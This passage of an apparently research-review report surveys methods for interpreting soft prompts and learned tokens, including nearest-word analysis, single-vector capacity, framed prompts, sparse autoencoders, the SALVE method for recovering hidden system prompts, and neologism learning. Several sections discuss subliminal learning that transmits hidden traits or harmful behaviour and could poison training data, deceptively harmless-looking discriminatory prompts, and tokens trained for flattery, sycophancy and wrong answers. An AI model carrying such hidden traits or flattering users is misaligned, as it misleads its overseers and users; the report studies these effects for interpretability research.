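This proof works for any true measure of distance. Khashabi and colleagues instead chose the word with the highest dot product, which isn't a true distance, but the conclusion is similar. If "honest" has the highest dot product with some vector, it also has the highest with every positive multiple of that vector.

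Khashabi and colleagues argue that these vectors don't all have the same effect on the model, because a deep network can respond in very different ways to small changes in its input. This is an intuition, not a proof, but it fits their results for different model sizes. On SST-2, a pull strong enough for at least 98% overlap lowered accuracy by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in the largest, with 1.5 billion.

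The results also depended on prompt length. With 14 or more tokens, the overlap was nearly complete and the loss of accuracy was small, but with four tokens the overlap was below 60%. A learned token has only one vector, so these experiments provide the least evidence about the case most relevant to this report.

They also show only that someone can deliberately make a misleading prompt. That is enough to establish the risk Khashabi and colleagues describe, in which a company sells a prompt for ranking job applicants that reads as harmless but discriminates against a minority. But the results don't measure how often the nearest words mislead after ordinary training.

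### What later work confirmed and revised

Recent work on larger models suggests that ordinary training often leaves the nearest word unchanged. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained prompts of 256 vectors to make a frozen model imitate a further-trained version of itself. Although the training did not push the vectors towards any text, between 84% and 100% of them still had their starting token as the nearest word across six models.

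In five of the six, the vectors had nevertheless moved far from the starting token, to a median cosine between 0.25 and 0.34 with it. At a cosine of 0.3, only 0.3², or 9%, of a vector's squared length lies along the starting token's direction. The starting token is still the nearest because all the others are even further away. If a developer starts the token *w* from "honest", "honest" may well remain its nearest word whether *w* has come to mean candour or brevity.

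The same problem affects more encouraging results. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) reports that the nearest word to a token trained to produce French was "French", with a cosine of 0.44 to 0.52. But the paper also gives the likely reason, that each such token started as the average of the words in its instruction.

Nearest neighbours can still be informative if the search includes more than text tokens. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) describes soft prompts of one to three vectors that help a vision-language model find objects in pictures. The vectors started as copies of the embedding for the space character, and their nearest text tokens stayed close to it. The paper also compares them with the vectors for small image patches. The nearest patches showed the object when the question didn't name it, but not when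 it did, presumably because the prompt then didn't have to supply that information.

### How much one vector can hold

Even a single vector can hold a long passage. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one trainable vector in front of a passage and adjusted it until the frozen model predicted nearly every token of the passage. With Llama-3.1-8B, this worked for passages of up to 1,568 tokens.

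There is a simple upper limit on what a vector can store. If it has $d$ numbers of $b$ bits each and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the number of arbitrary tokens $N$ satisfies

$$N\le\frac{d\,b}{\log_2|V|}$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, a vector holds 4,096 16-bit numbers and the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so one vector can encode at most about 3,860 arbitrary tokens. Real passages are easier to encode because the model can already predict some of their tokens. Kuratov and colleagues estimated that the model predicted an average of 1,094 more tokens correctly with the vector than without it.

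They also tried random sequences of words, which the model can hardly predict, and still stored up to 792 tokens. By their measure, the vector contributed about 4,900 bits of information for passages from books and 4,500 for random words, so its capacity hardly depended on whether the text made sense.

Vectors trained for the same 64-token passage from different random starts lay far apart, often no more similar than vectors for different passages. Distance can therefore mislead, since two vectors can share a nearest word but do different things, or lie far apart but do the same thing.

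Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found a weakness in the original test. It required 99% of tokens to be right, but the model saw the correct preceding text at each step. The few errors fell mostly on the first two tokens, so a model generating the passage on its own often went wrong at the start. Tarasov and colleagues lengthened the passage one token at a time, continuing only while the model reproduced all of it perfectly. Llama-3.1-8B still reproduced 1,438 tokens on average, so most of the capacity found by the original test remains under the stricter one.

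They then tested whether a model could use such a vector as a representation of the text. They put it in front of the original text in HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 61.9% to about 40%, even though the model could still read the text. Guessing would score 25%. On a test where the model had to write out its answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm.

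Preventing the first several layers from using the vector restored accuracy on HellaSwag but left the model unable to reproduce the passage. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the vector works by "brittle steering", pushing the model through a fixed recitation without giving it content it can use for anything else. This is perhaps unsurprising, since they trained the vector only for recitation, but it shows that a vector can have a large, exact effect without representing a concept.

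The effect also depends on the network that processes the vector. When Tarasov and colleagues kept only the first layer of Qwen3-8B and briefly retrained it, one vector could hold 119 tokens. That rose to 625 tokens with eight layers and 774 with all 36. The trend was similar in most of the other models, which supports Khashabi and colleagues' argument about depth.

Some trained vectors partly reflect the meaning of the text they store. *On the Semantic and Syntactic Information Encoded in Proto-Tokens* (Bondarenko, Palkin and Tikunov, 2026) studies a method that reconstructs a text from two trained vectors in a single pass. In two-dimensional plots, paraphrases of the same text clustered together for one of the vectors but only weakly for the other. Forcing the second vector to match a standard embedding of the text's meaning harmed reconstruction, but requiring only that similar texts have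 similar vectors did not. The plots are weak evidence, but the last result suggests that researchers can impose some order on these vectors without losing the texts they store.

### Training prompts to be readable

If reading a finished prompt is unreliable, researchers could try to train one that people can read. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements. A prompt is faithful if its nearest words have the same effect as the vectors, and scrutable if a person can understand those words. Khashabi and colleagues' prompts were often perfectly scrutable and lost little accuracy, but they were not faithful.

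Using only real words guarantees faithfulness. Patel and colleagues first tried a method called PEZ, which trains a vector but always gives the model the embedding of the nearest word. On BoolQ with a small T5 model, PEZ scored 38%, the same as no prompt, while the best ordinary soft prompt scored 62%. These scores sum to 100%, as they would if the model always answered "no" with PEZ and always "yes" with the soft prompt, so the comparison may be weak evidence about readability. "Yes" also recurs among the nearest words of the soft prompts they print, along with many unrelated Romanian words.

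They then turned to RLPrompt, which searches for effective sequences of real words by reinforcement learning, and added a penalty for unnatural text. The penalty used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a sequence $P_1,\dots,P_L$ is to another language model, here GPT2-XL:

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log p(P_i\mid P_1,\dots,P_{i-1})\Big)$$

On SST-2, the penalty reduced accuracy from 81% to 71% for five-word prompts and from 78% to 69% for fifteen-word prompts, without making the prompts readable. One five-word prompt changed from "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" to "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". One fifteen-word prompt became little more than "Site", "Manager" and "State" repeated, which has low perplexity because repetition is easy to predict. The penalty worked somewhat better on rewriting reviews in a different style, where the content score fell by about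 10% but individual words became easier to understand.

Patel and colleagues see a fundamental trade-off between readability and performance. They acknowledge that their results also fit a simpler explanation, that perplexity may be a poor measure of readability. They used small, old models, so the performance lost by making prompts more readable may not be the same size in current ones.

### Distance is weak evidence of meaning

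Finding the words nearest to a vector takes little compute and can help researchers decide what to test, but it can't establish what the vector means. A vector may have a describable meaning even if its nearest words make no sense. Zhang and colleagues, for example, described the effect of one of their prompts, trained for mathematics, by comparing the model's predictions with and without it. The prompt made words like "But" and "Check" more likely and "So" and "Thus" less likely, because the model checked its intermediate results before moving on.

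They nevertheless conclude that such a prompt contains no message that words can express. Their evidence is that the prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the frozen model's predictions and those of the model it was imitating, while written instructions to check the work closed at most 2.1%. This shows only that those instructions could not replace the prompt, since a description can be correct about what a vector does and still fail to produce the same behaviour.

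Descriptions other than the nearest words can recover part of a soft prompt's effect. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) trained a language model to translate soft prompts into text. When used as prompts, these translations kept 32% of the original performance on average. At least some of what the vectors contained could therefore be put into words, although finding those words required a model that processed the vectors rather than a search for their neighbours.

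## Asking the model to describe a soft prompt

The frozen model can process the soft prompt's vectors, so a researcher can put them in the input and ask, in ordinary words, what they mean. As with a learned token, ordinary training doesn't reward a correct description, so the answer may be wrong. The vectors also still affect the model's output while it answers, so a soft prompt that shortens replies will shorten the model's description of it.

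### Training the vectors inside a sentence

*Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) starts from instructions whose wording is known. The researchers gave Gemma 3 4B the instruction "Be concise." and recorded its predictions. They then removed the instruction and trained four vectors to reproduce those predictions. They used KL divergence to measure how far the new predictions were from the originals. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

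Training closed 97% of the gap when the vectors were in their usual place, in front of the user's message. But when the researchers asked the model what the vectors meant, its best answer was a muddled one about summarizing the initial instruction "in a concise way". Other answers, such as "Rewrite.", had nothing to do with brevity.

The researchers then trained the vectors inside short frames picked at random at each step: "Be ___.", "Act ___.", "Please ___.", "You should ___." and the blank on its own. This closed 99% of the gap, and the answers now included "Be concise." and "Please be brief and concise." The two soft prompts had nearly the same effect on behaviour, but the model could properly describe only one.

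A second pair of soft prompts made the model reply in Spanish. When the researchers asked the model about the vectors trained in front of the message, it always answered in Spanish, following the instruction instead of describing it. When they asked about the framed vectors, it answered in English, "Please respond in Spanish."

The researchers suggest that the frame gives the command, so the vectors only have to represent what is commanded, as an ordinary word would. If so, a learned token should have an advantage over a standard soft prompt, because developers normally train it inside sentences.

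An experiment in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* also suggests that context matters. It used ten vectors that made a small model add or multiply the numbers in a list, with no written instruction. When asked about the vectors alone, the model produced fragments of Hebrew, Greek and other scripts. When "53, 93" followed the vectors in the question, the model often described the task correctly. The addition prompt gave "What is the sum of the two numbers: 53 and 93?" and the multiplication prompt gave "Multiply 53 by 93.", a difference that the numbers alone can't explain.

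Even in the right context, the model could give a bad description of a prompt that worked well. The prompt for adding one-digit numbers gave the right sum for 96% of new examples, but the model tended to describe it as a prompt for continuing a sequence.

The evidence for frames comes from only three targets. For two of them, a short English phrase produced exactly the behaviour that the soft prompts had to copy, so a perfect verbal description existed. No known phrase produced the third. The researchers created it with a steering vector, a direction added to the model's activations, which changed the model's usual helpful style to that of a brooding literary narrator. They then trained soft prompts to imitate the result.

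Here the framed vectors closed 66% of the gap, compared with 76% for ordinary placement. One description, "Be a dark, brooding, and intensely self-aware narrator", fits the behaviour well. "Emulate J.G. Ballard" is also reasonable, but another answer was an instruction to become a conduit for the voice of "Iaeb Jagthos", a name the model seems to have invented. The frames may have encouraged such answers, since "Be ___" and "Act ___" can both be completed with a character's name.

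### Comparing features inside the model

Framing also changed the activations that the vectors produced. To compare them, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of recognisable parts. In a common version, the autoencoder takes an activation $x$ and computes

$$z=\max(0,\;W x+b),\qquad \hat{x}=c+\sum_j z_j\,d_j$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, and $z_j$ is how strongly that feature is present. The autoencoder learns $W$, $b$, $c$ and the directions from a large number of activations, by minimising

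$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j z_j$$

The first term requires the features to add up to something close to the original activation. The second term penalises using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the available features are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation exactly from the first two features, with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone, with strength 5. The total strength is 7 with two features and 5 with one, so the penalty favours the single feature. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest. One such label is "length / brevity".

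In a middle layer of Gemma, the written instruction "Be concise." activated 532 features. The soft prompt in front of the message activated only 5 of these, mostly ones that respond to unusual input. The framed soft prompt activated 36, including those labelled for conciseness and brevity. For the Spanish instruction, which activated 210 features, the counts were 10 and 27.

The framed prompt clearly came closer, but it shared only 36 of the written instruction's 532 features (7%). Its predictions still matched the instruction's almost perfectly. Two quite different internal states may have led to the same behaviour, or counting shared features may be a poor way to compare them.

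The count may be unreliable because an autoencoder trained on ordinary text can fail on activations that ordinary text doesn't produce. For the unframed "concise" prompt, its error in this layer was about 50 times its error for random tokens, so the few features it found don't reliably show what the activations contained.

The count also tends to be higher for prompts that activate more features. In the narrator experiment, the steering vector activated 3,579 features. The unframed prompt activated 21 features and shared all of them with the steering vector. The framed prompt activated 92 and shared 73, which is more features but a smaller proportion of its own. Neither prompt activated the steering vector's strongest features, which concerned tone. The labels of the shared features are better evidence than their number, although people assign those labels from examples too, and can get them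 wrong.

### Recovering a hidden instruction

A developer who trains a token usually has examples but no known instruction to compare the token with. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) tried to recover an instruction that nobody could find by reading the examples.

Their examples come from subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. One language model, the teacher, has a trait, such as a love of cats, which may come from its system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation). The teacher then does an unrelated task, such as continuing lists of numbers. A second model, the student, trains on those lists and sometimes acquires the trait, although the lists never mention cats. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" as a reply such a student may give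 when asked about its favourite animal. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student start as the same model. It can also transmit harmful behaviour, so someone could use it to poison training data.

Hu and colleagues instructed Qwen2.5-7B to love a particular animal and had it produce 10,000 lists of numbers. Their method, SALVE, first trains 128 vectors in place of the system prompt, so that the same model predicts those lists without the instruction. The next step is to prompt the model to repeat its system prompt. The answers are often generic, such as "You are a helpful assistant", so the last step is to search through many possible answers.

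The search builds each answer one sentence at a time. It keeps four partial texts and samples 16 next sentences for each, which gives 64 candidates. It tries every candidate as an ordinary system prompt, without the vectors, and measures the model's loss in predicting 256 of the number lists. The four best candidates go on to the next round. After 12 rounds, SALVE returns the text with the lowest loss from any round.

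The soft prompt is therefore only a source of candidate descriptions, and the choice between them depends on how well each one works on the data. This is stricter than accepting the model's first answer, because the final text has to work without the vectors.

Hu and colleagues ran SALVE five times for each of four animals (cats, dogs, eagles and owls), and 18 of the 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". LARGO, an earlier method, also asks the model about a soft prompt, but it takes a single answer each time and restarts training from it. It named the right animal in 7 runs, none of them for owls. Its best-fitting answer for owls mentioned a passion for "Bumblebee like birds".

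Seven other methods never named the animal. One of them showed GPT-5.4-mini some of the number lists and the scores of earlier attempts, and let it propose new prompts for 50 rounds. The model wrote sensible instructions for continuing lists of numbers. When Hu and colleagues replaced the love of animals with an instruction to use only the digits 6 and 7, the same method found the rule in all five runs. The vectors were evidently most useful when the data contained no clues that a reader could recognize.

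The sentence-by-sentence search mattered less in this test. A simpler version of SALVE, which samples complete descriptions and keeps the best one, also named the animal in 18 of 20 runs.

SALVE could also name the animal when the student had hardly changed, as with two Llama models. The number lists contained the information, but the student had barely learned it through the usual training. Hu and colleagues then trained only the student's embedding table, and the student showed the preference more strongly than with the usual method, which adjusts the layers. They trained the whole table, so it's unclear how much of a hidden trait a single new row would pick up. But a developer who trains a token on one model's outputs can't rule out a hidden trait by reading those outputs, because it would be a shortcut feature that human readers can't see.

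### Why a close fit need not name the trait

Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that the data identify the teacher's prompt. Let $p(y\mid x,s)$ be the probability that the frozen model gives to response $y$ when the request is $x$ and the system prompt is $s$. If the teacher's prompt is $s^{*}$, the average loss of any other prompt is

$$\mathcal{L}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[H\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^{*})\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,s^{*})\,\Vert\,p(\cdot\mid x,s)\big)\big]$$

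The first term is the entropy of the teacher's responses, which measures how unpredictable they are and doesn't depend on $s$. The second is the KL divergence between the teacher's probabilities and those under $s$. It is never negative, and it is zero when $s=s^{*}$, so no prompt has a lower loss than the teacher's own.

Hu and colleagues extend a result by Nikolaou and colleagues to show that no other prompt does equally well. For almost every setting of a model's weights, two different texts never produce exactly the same output probabilities, so any prompt other than $s^{*}$ has a divergence above zero.

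The proof is sound, but the experiment doesn't meet its assumptions. The proof uses the average over all the responses the teacher might give, whereas SALVE has a finite sample. Hu and colleagues also generated the lists with settings that excluded unlikely tokens and discouraged repetition, and then removed badly formatted answers. The data therefore don't follow $p(y\mid x,s^{*})$ exactly, so even with unlimited data a prompt other than $s^{*}$ could fit them slightly better.

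The larger problem is that the proof concerns the exact wording of the best prompt, not its meaning. "You love cats." and "You love cats!" count as different prompts, and the proof doesn't establish a minimum difference between their losses. It also doesn't show that a prompt with nearly the lowest loss must mean something similar to the best one. The proof therefore guarantees nothing about a search that stops short of the optimum, as every practical search does.

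The results show that this matters. The gap in the table below is the difference in loss between using no system prompt and using the teacher's.

| System prompt | Loss | Gap closed | Runs that named the animal | Model then names it as its favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.523 | 0% | – | 4% |
| Unreadable text with the lowest loss | 0.452 | 63% | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 65% | 7 of 20 | 38% |
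| SALVE, complete descriptions | 0.441 | 73% | 18 of 20 | 86% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 76% | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| The teacher's own prompt | 0.410 | 100% | – | 98% |

Strings of unrelated words and code closed 63% of the gap without naming the animal, but they barely affected the model's stated preference. LARGO's prompts fitted the data only slightly better but affected that preference much more. A low loss on number lists is therefore weak evidence that a prompt has captured the trait. SALVE's success also depended on drawing its candidates from the model's own fluent answers. Its prompts could be longer too, up to 256 tokens, while the unreadable texts in the table had only about 30 tokens, the same as the teacher's prompt.

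The loss was an even worse guide when no written prompt had produced the data. Hu and colleagues used a steering vector instead of a prompt to make teachers love an animal, testing nine animals and three models. SALVE named the animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, the candidates included a text that named the animal, but SALVE selected a different text with a lower loss.

Some of the 22 successes also depend on generous scoring, because any mention of the animal counted. One recovered prompt asked whether all dogs should be spayed or neutered, which does not describe loving dogs.

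A description can be partly right and partly wrong. Hu and colleagues also tested SALVE on real preference data (pairs of a preferred and a rejected reply). They selected pairs that would train a model to be sycophantic, that is, to flatter and agree with the user. One recovered prompt contained a promise to say nothing negative about people, followed by "I'm very judgmental about carbs." The promise fits sycophancy, but the remark about carbs seems to be invented.

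A description can get the topic right but reverse the instruction. In another test, the training data contained harmful requests and answers in a secret code that the model had learned. For Gemma 4 31B, the recovered prompts were often promises to refuse harmful requests. Hu and colleagues suspect that the model's safety training influenced what it wrote.

### A translator trained on known tasks

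Researchers can train a model to describe vectors instead of relying on its untrained ability to do so. Kongsomjit and colleagues trained soft prompts for Llama 3.1 8B on 539 language tasks and paired each soft prompt with the task's written instructions and ten paraphrases of them. They then trained a copy of the model to produce the instructions from the soft prompt's vectors, and tested this copy on soft prompts for 96 other tasks.

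When used as prompts, the translations kept 32% of the soft prompts' performance. Performance here is a score from 0 to 1 for how much the model's output overlaps with the correct output. The soft prompts averaged 0.70 and the translations 0.22. InSPEcT, an earlier method that inserts a soft prompt's activations into a question about the task, kept 13%.

The 32% figure makes the translator look worse than it is. The original written instructions scored only about 0.24 on the training tasks, so a perfect translation would probably also have kept only about a third of the performance. A trained soft prompt can convey much more than the instructions, such as the usual length and wording of the right answers. About a quarter of the translations did at least as well as the true instructions. This comparison slightly favours the translations because Kongsomjit and colleagues generated ten for each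 task and chose the one that worked best on the training examples.

Zhang and colleagues' tests of their mathematics prompt, which makes a model check its work, also suggest why text often can't replace a soft prompt. They blocked different parts of the input from using the prompt's vectors. When only the answer's tokens could use them, the prompt kept 80% of its effect. When every answer token also had to receive the same average information from the vectors in one layer, the effect fell to 28%. Different points in the answer apparently draw on different information, which a general instruction to check the work doesn't supply. Zhang and colleagues tested only one prompt, so this may not hold for others.

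The translator's descriptions are fluent even when they are wrong. It correctly described a prompt for sorting film reviews into positive and negative. But it described a prompt for grading reviews on a five-point scale as one for sorting sentences into invitations, requests to retweet and other information. Its description of a prompt for judging whether one sentence could be the cause of another was about explanations for plot holes, which was right about plausibility but wrong about the setting.

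A more basic problem with using such a translator to check what vectors have learned is that its training labels are the instructions people wrote for each task, so it learns to describe the intended task. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that it describes what a task is and not how the soft prompt solves it.

If many of the soft prompts had learned shortcuts, their labels would still describe the intended tasks, so training would teach the translator to name the intended task even when the vectors encoded a shortcut. For vectors that recognised candid replies by their brevity, "identify candid replies" would be the kind of answer it had learned to give. To detect the shortcut, a translator would need training examples whose labels describe what the vectors actually respond to, and those are much harder to collect.

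### Descriptions written without the soft prompt

A correct description is evidence about the vectors only if the model would not have written it without them. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* tests this directly with its soft prompts for finding objects in pictures.

The model received each training picture with the soft prompt and described the objects it was supposed to find. It then condensed these descriptions into one written instruction. The researchers gave this instruction to the frozen model without the soft prompt and measured how accurately it located objects in new pictures, on a scale from 0 to 100. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with no soft prompt at any stage.

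| What the frozen model received | Average score over 20 datasets |
|---|---|
| Names of the objects | 10.8 |
| Names and hand-written instructions | 11.3 |
| Description written without the soft prompt | 12.2 |
| Description written with the soft prompt | 12.5 |
| The soft prompt itself | 14.7 |

Only 0.3 points of the 12.5 score came from the soft prompt, since looking at the pictures and summarising them was enough to reach 12.2. The score is therefore weak evidence that the model had put the soft prompt's content into words, even though it beat the hand-written instructions and equalled the best result from a method that searches for written prompts.

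Even that difference may be noise. Adding the soft prompt improved the description by an average of 1.9 points on ten datasets and made it worse by an average of 1.4 on the other ten. The results come from single runs, and retraining soft prompts from different random starts changed their scores by far more than 0.3 points on most of the datasets tested. The gains were largest for aerial photographs (4.1 points) and documents (2.6), so the vectors may have helped where the model's own descriptions were weak.

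This control matters most when the right answer is easy to guess. A model asked to repeat its system prompt is unlikely to mention owls by chance, so the control is less important for SALVE's results with animals. "Be concise." is a much more common instruction, and a model might suggest it even without the vectors.

Hu and colleagues' tests on preference data contain an accidental example. They gave each recovered prompt to Claude Sonnet 5, which made five guesses about the behaviour the data would teach, and a second copy judged whether any guess was right. They repeated this ten times per prompt. For comparison, they also ran SALVE on randomly chosen preference data, where the guesses almost never matched the traits under study. One of those runs returned an empty prompt, but Claude still included sycophancy among its guesses in four of the ten attempts.

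## Neologism learning: new words trained on example answers

Neologism learning trains a new token, *w*, on example answers to requests such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a *w* answer." The token is trained inside a sentence, much as the vectors were in the soft prompts that a model could describe best. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed the method as a way for people and models to share new words. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues then trained tokens for seven simple concepts, asked the model what they meant and tested its answers.

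### The argument for new shared words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim start from the premise that people and models divide the world into different concepts. Their example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match in which the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a top professional. The move surprised experts and may have come from a pattern people had no concept for. But people can sometimes learn such concepts. Schut and colleagues found new ones in the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four leading grandmasters.

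A single word for a concept like this would combine easily with the rest of the language, as in "a *w* answer, but shorter". A new word might also stop researchers from assuming that a model's concept is the same as theirs. In 2017 OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A familiar word like "sentiment" makes it easy to overlook differences between the network's concept and ours.

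Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that the gap between human and model concepts is more likely to widen as models come to outperform people than to close without help, as some people expect, because people don't yet know how to do what such models do. They also answer those who would prefer a complete map of a model's internal circuits by pointing out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't understand the worm.

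The objection that existing words are enough is harder to answer. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a long description might exist for any concept, but say it would be too cumbersome to use, like having to define "house" every time we mentioned one. This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't establish the claim in their title that we can't understand AI without them.

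The first experiments used a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma. One new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a given length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met these limits when the request used "ensure", but met them much more often with the new word. Another new word was meant to make answers more varied. When asked repeatedly for a number from 1 to 9, Gemma chose 5 and 7 so often that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. The new word raised that chance considerably.

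A third word was meant to describe answers that Gemma itself would score highly. Gemma scored several of its answers to each question, and training favoured the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. Requests for an "extremely *w*" answer then produced answers that Gemma scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not *w*". Gemma refused one "extremely not *w*" request, for a tiramisu recipe, on safety grounds, and refusals were often among its lowest-scoring answers. The difference in scores is small, and the ordinary word "good" might have had a similar effect in place of *w*.

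### Training seven tokens

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues used the larger Gemma 3 4B. For each concept, they took 700 questions from LIMA, a varied collection of requests, and had a stronger model answer them with an added instruction, such as "Be as concise as possible." Three answers per question gave 2,100 training examples. They then replaced the instruction with "Give me a *w* answer." Each example also included a rejected answer showing Gemma's default behavior. They tested the model on 100 other questions.

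The training loss, called APO-up, compares the current token with the token as it was before training. For a request $x$ with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, let

$$r_c=\ln\frac{p_{v}(y_c\mid x)}{p_{v_0}(y_c\mid x)},\qquad r_r=\ln\frac{p_{v}(y_r\mid x)}{p_{v_0}(y_r\mid x)}$$

where $v$ is the token's current embedding and $v_0$ is its starting value. A positive $r_c$ means that training has made the chosen answer more likely. The loss is

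$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\sigma\big(\beta(r_c-r_r)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(\beta r_c\big),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

The first term falls as the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. The second falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely in absolute terms. Both level off, so an example that the model already handles well has little further influence. The constant $\beta$, which was 0.2 in the earlier experiments, sets how quickly they do so. (Both papers print a plus sign where the first term subtracts the starting model's ratio, but the explanation in words calls for the minus sign used here.)

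With $\beta$ = 0.2, three cases show why the second term is needed:

| Case | $r_c$ | $r_r$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Chosen answer more likely, rejected less likely | 10 | −10 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Both less likely, rejected more so | −10 | −30 | 0.02 | 2.13 | 2.15 |

The first term is the same in the last two rows, even though the chosen answer has become about 22,000 times less likely in the last row. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim encountered this problem in early experiments, where both probabilities fell and the model's text degenerated.

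The choice of loss made a large difference for some concepts. By the measure explained below, tokens trained with APO-up produced 92% of the intended change in behaviour on average, compared with 70% for tokens trained only to make the chosen answers likely. For the token meant to make Gemma use the word "like" often, the figures were 103% and 30%.

In a variant of the method, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues limited the growth of the embedding norm by adding a penalty of $0.1\times\max(\lVert v\rVert-1,\,0)$ to the loss. The penalty is zero for norms up to 1 and rises linearly above that, so a norm of 3 adds 0.2 to the loss.

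### Asking Gemma what the tokens mean

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues collected two kinds of self-description from Gemma. They asked it for synonyms of each token, and they gave it twelve open-ended requests, such as "describe what *w* responses are", supplying the opening words of each reply. They also asked nearly the same open-ended questions without the token. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger Google model, condensed the answers with and without the token into a single instruction.

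They checked these descriptions by plug-in evaluation, which replaces the token with the description and measures how much of the behaviour remains:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{x-b}{t-b}$$

Here $b$ is Gemma's average score with no added request, $t$ is the average for the training answers, and $x$ is the average with the token or description being tested. A program counted words and sentences, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored flattery, refusal, and wrongness from 1 to 10.

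| Concept | Gemma's default → training answers | Token | Long description | First synonym | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 778 → 1,512 words | 36% | 39% | −1% | 24% |
| Short answers | 787 → 90 words | 105% | 110% | 36% | 58% |
| Single sentences | 42.9 → 1.2 sentences | 98% | 98% | 86% | 86% |
| Frequent "like" | 0.3% → 9.0% of words | 103% | 32% | 2% | 5% |
| Flattery | 1.6 → 8.5 | 103% | 100% | 17% | 33% |
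| Refusals | 1.3 → 9.1 | 95% | 76% | 23% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 1.3 → 7.6 | 103% | 127% | 13% | 24% |
| Average | | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The tokens worked well for every concept except long answers, where Gemma wrote 1,046 words on average. The long descriptions did nearly as well overall, but their average includes scores above 100%, and capping those at 100% lowers it to 78%. Single words did much worse. The first synonyms averaged 25%, or 15% without "statement", the unusually successful synonym for single sentences.

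Gemma learned much less from examples in the prompt. Ten examples closed 46% of the gap on five of the concepts, compared with 101% for the tokens. Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96% with the same kind of prompt, so the tokens' advantage may be smaller for a model that learns better from context.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues also trained tokens for five concepts from the benchmark AxBench, such as references to islands or to payments. For these, Gemma itself wrote the training answers, following a written description of the concept. The tokens' overall scores averaged 1.79 out of 2, compared with 1.82 for the training answers, so the tokens were about as effective as the English descriptions they replaced.

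### The "lack" answer

A machine-only synonym is an ordinary word that has the same effect on models as a learned token, although people see no link in meaning. The idea came from an early experiment in which Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained a token on single-sentence answers, then prompted Gemma for ten synonyms. The output described the token as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed words such as "no", "absence", "void" and "lack".

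Adding "Give me a lack answer" to a question reduced Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the etymology was invented and "lack" looked like a mistake. That reduction is 65% of the gap. Asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, Gemma ended its answer with "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. Gemini's embeddings were not part of the training, so the effect can't depend on a quirk of Gemma's.

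*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the research, argues that "lack" describes the token better than "single-sentence" because asking for a single sentence doesn't produce the same terse tone. That may be true of the tone, but the token brought the average down to 1.9 sentences, far below the 15.8 for "lack".

The effect could have simpler explanations. A "lack answer" could be one that lacks detail. People might guess this too, but nobody asked them. The paper notes that "lack" shares no tokens with "laconic" or any other synonym of brevity its authors know. But according to an online summary of the conference version, GPT-5's answers also shrank, from 29 sentences to 5.5, and GPT-5 sometimes mentioned "laconic". It may have read "lack" as a misspelling or short form of that word.

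Other nouns in the same position also had large effects. Asking Gemma for a "text answer" reduced the average to 17.7 sentences, almost as much as "lack" did, while a "record answer" changed nothing. We'd need results for a few hundred randomly chosen nouns to find out how unusual "lack" is. If many of them shorten answers, much of the effect may come from the odd phrasing.

### What plug-in evaluation proves

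Plug-in evaluation measures whether a description works as an instruction, so it is stricter than judging whether the description sounds plausible. However, a wrong description can still score high, and a correct one can score low.

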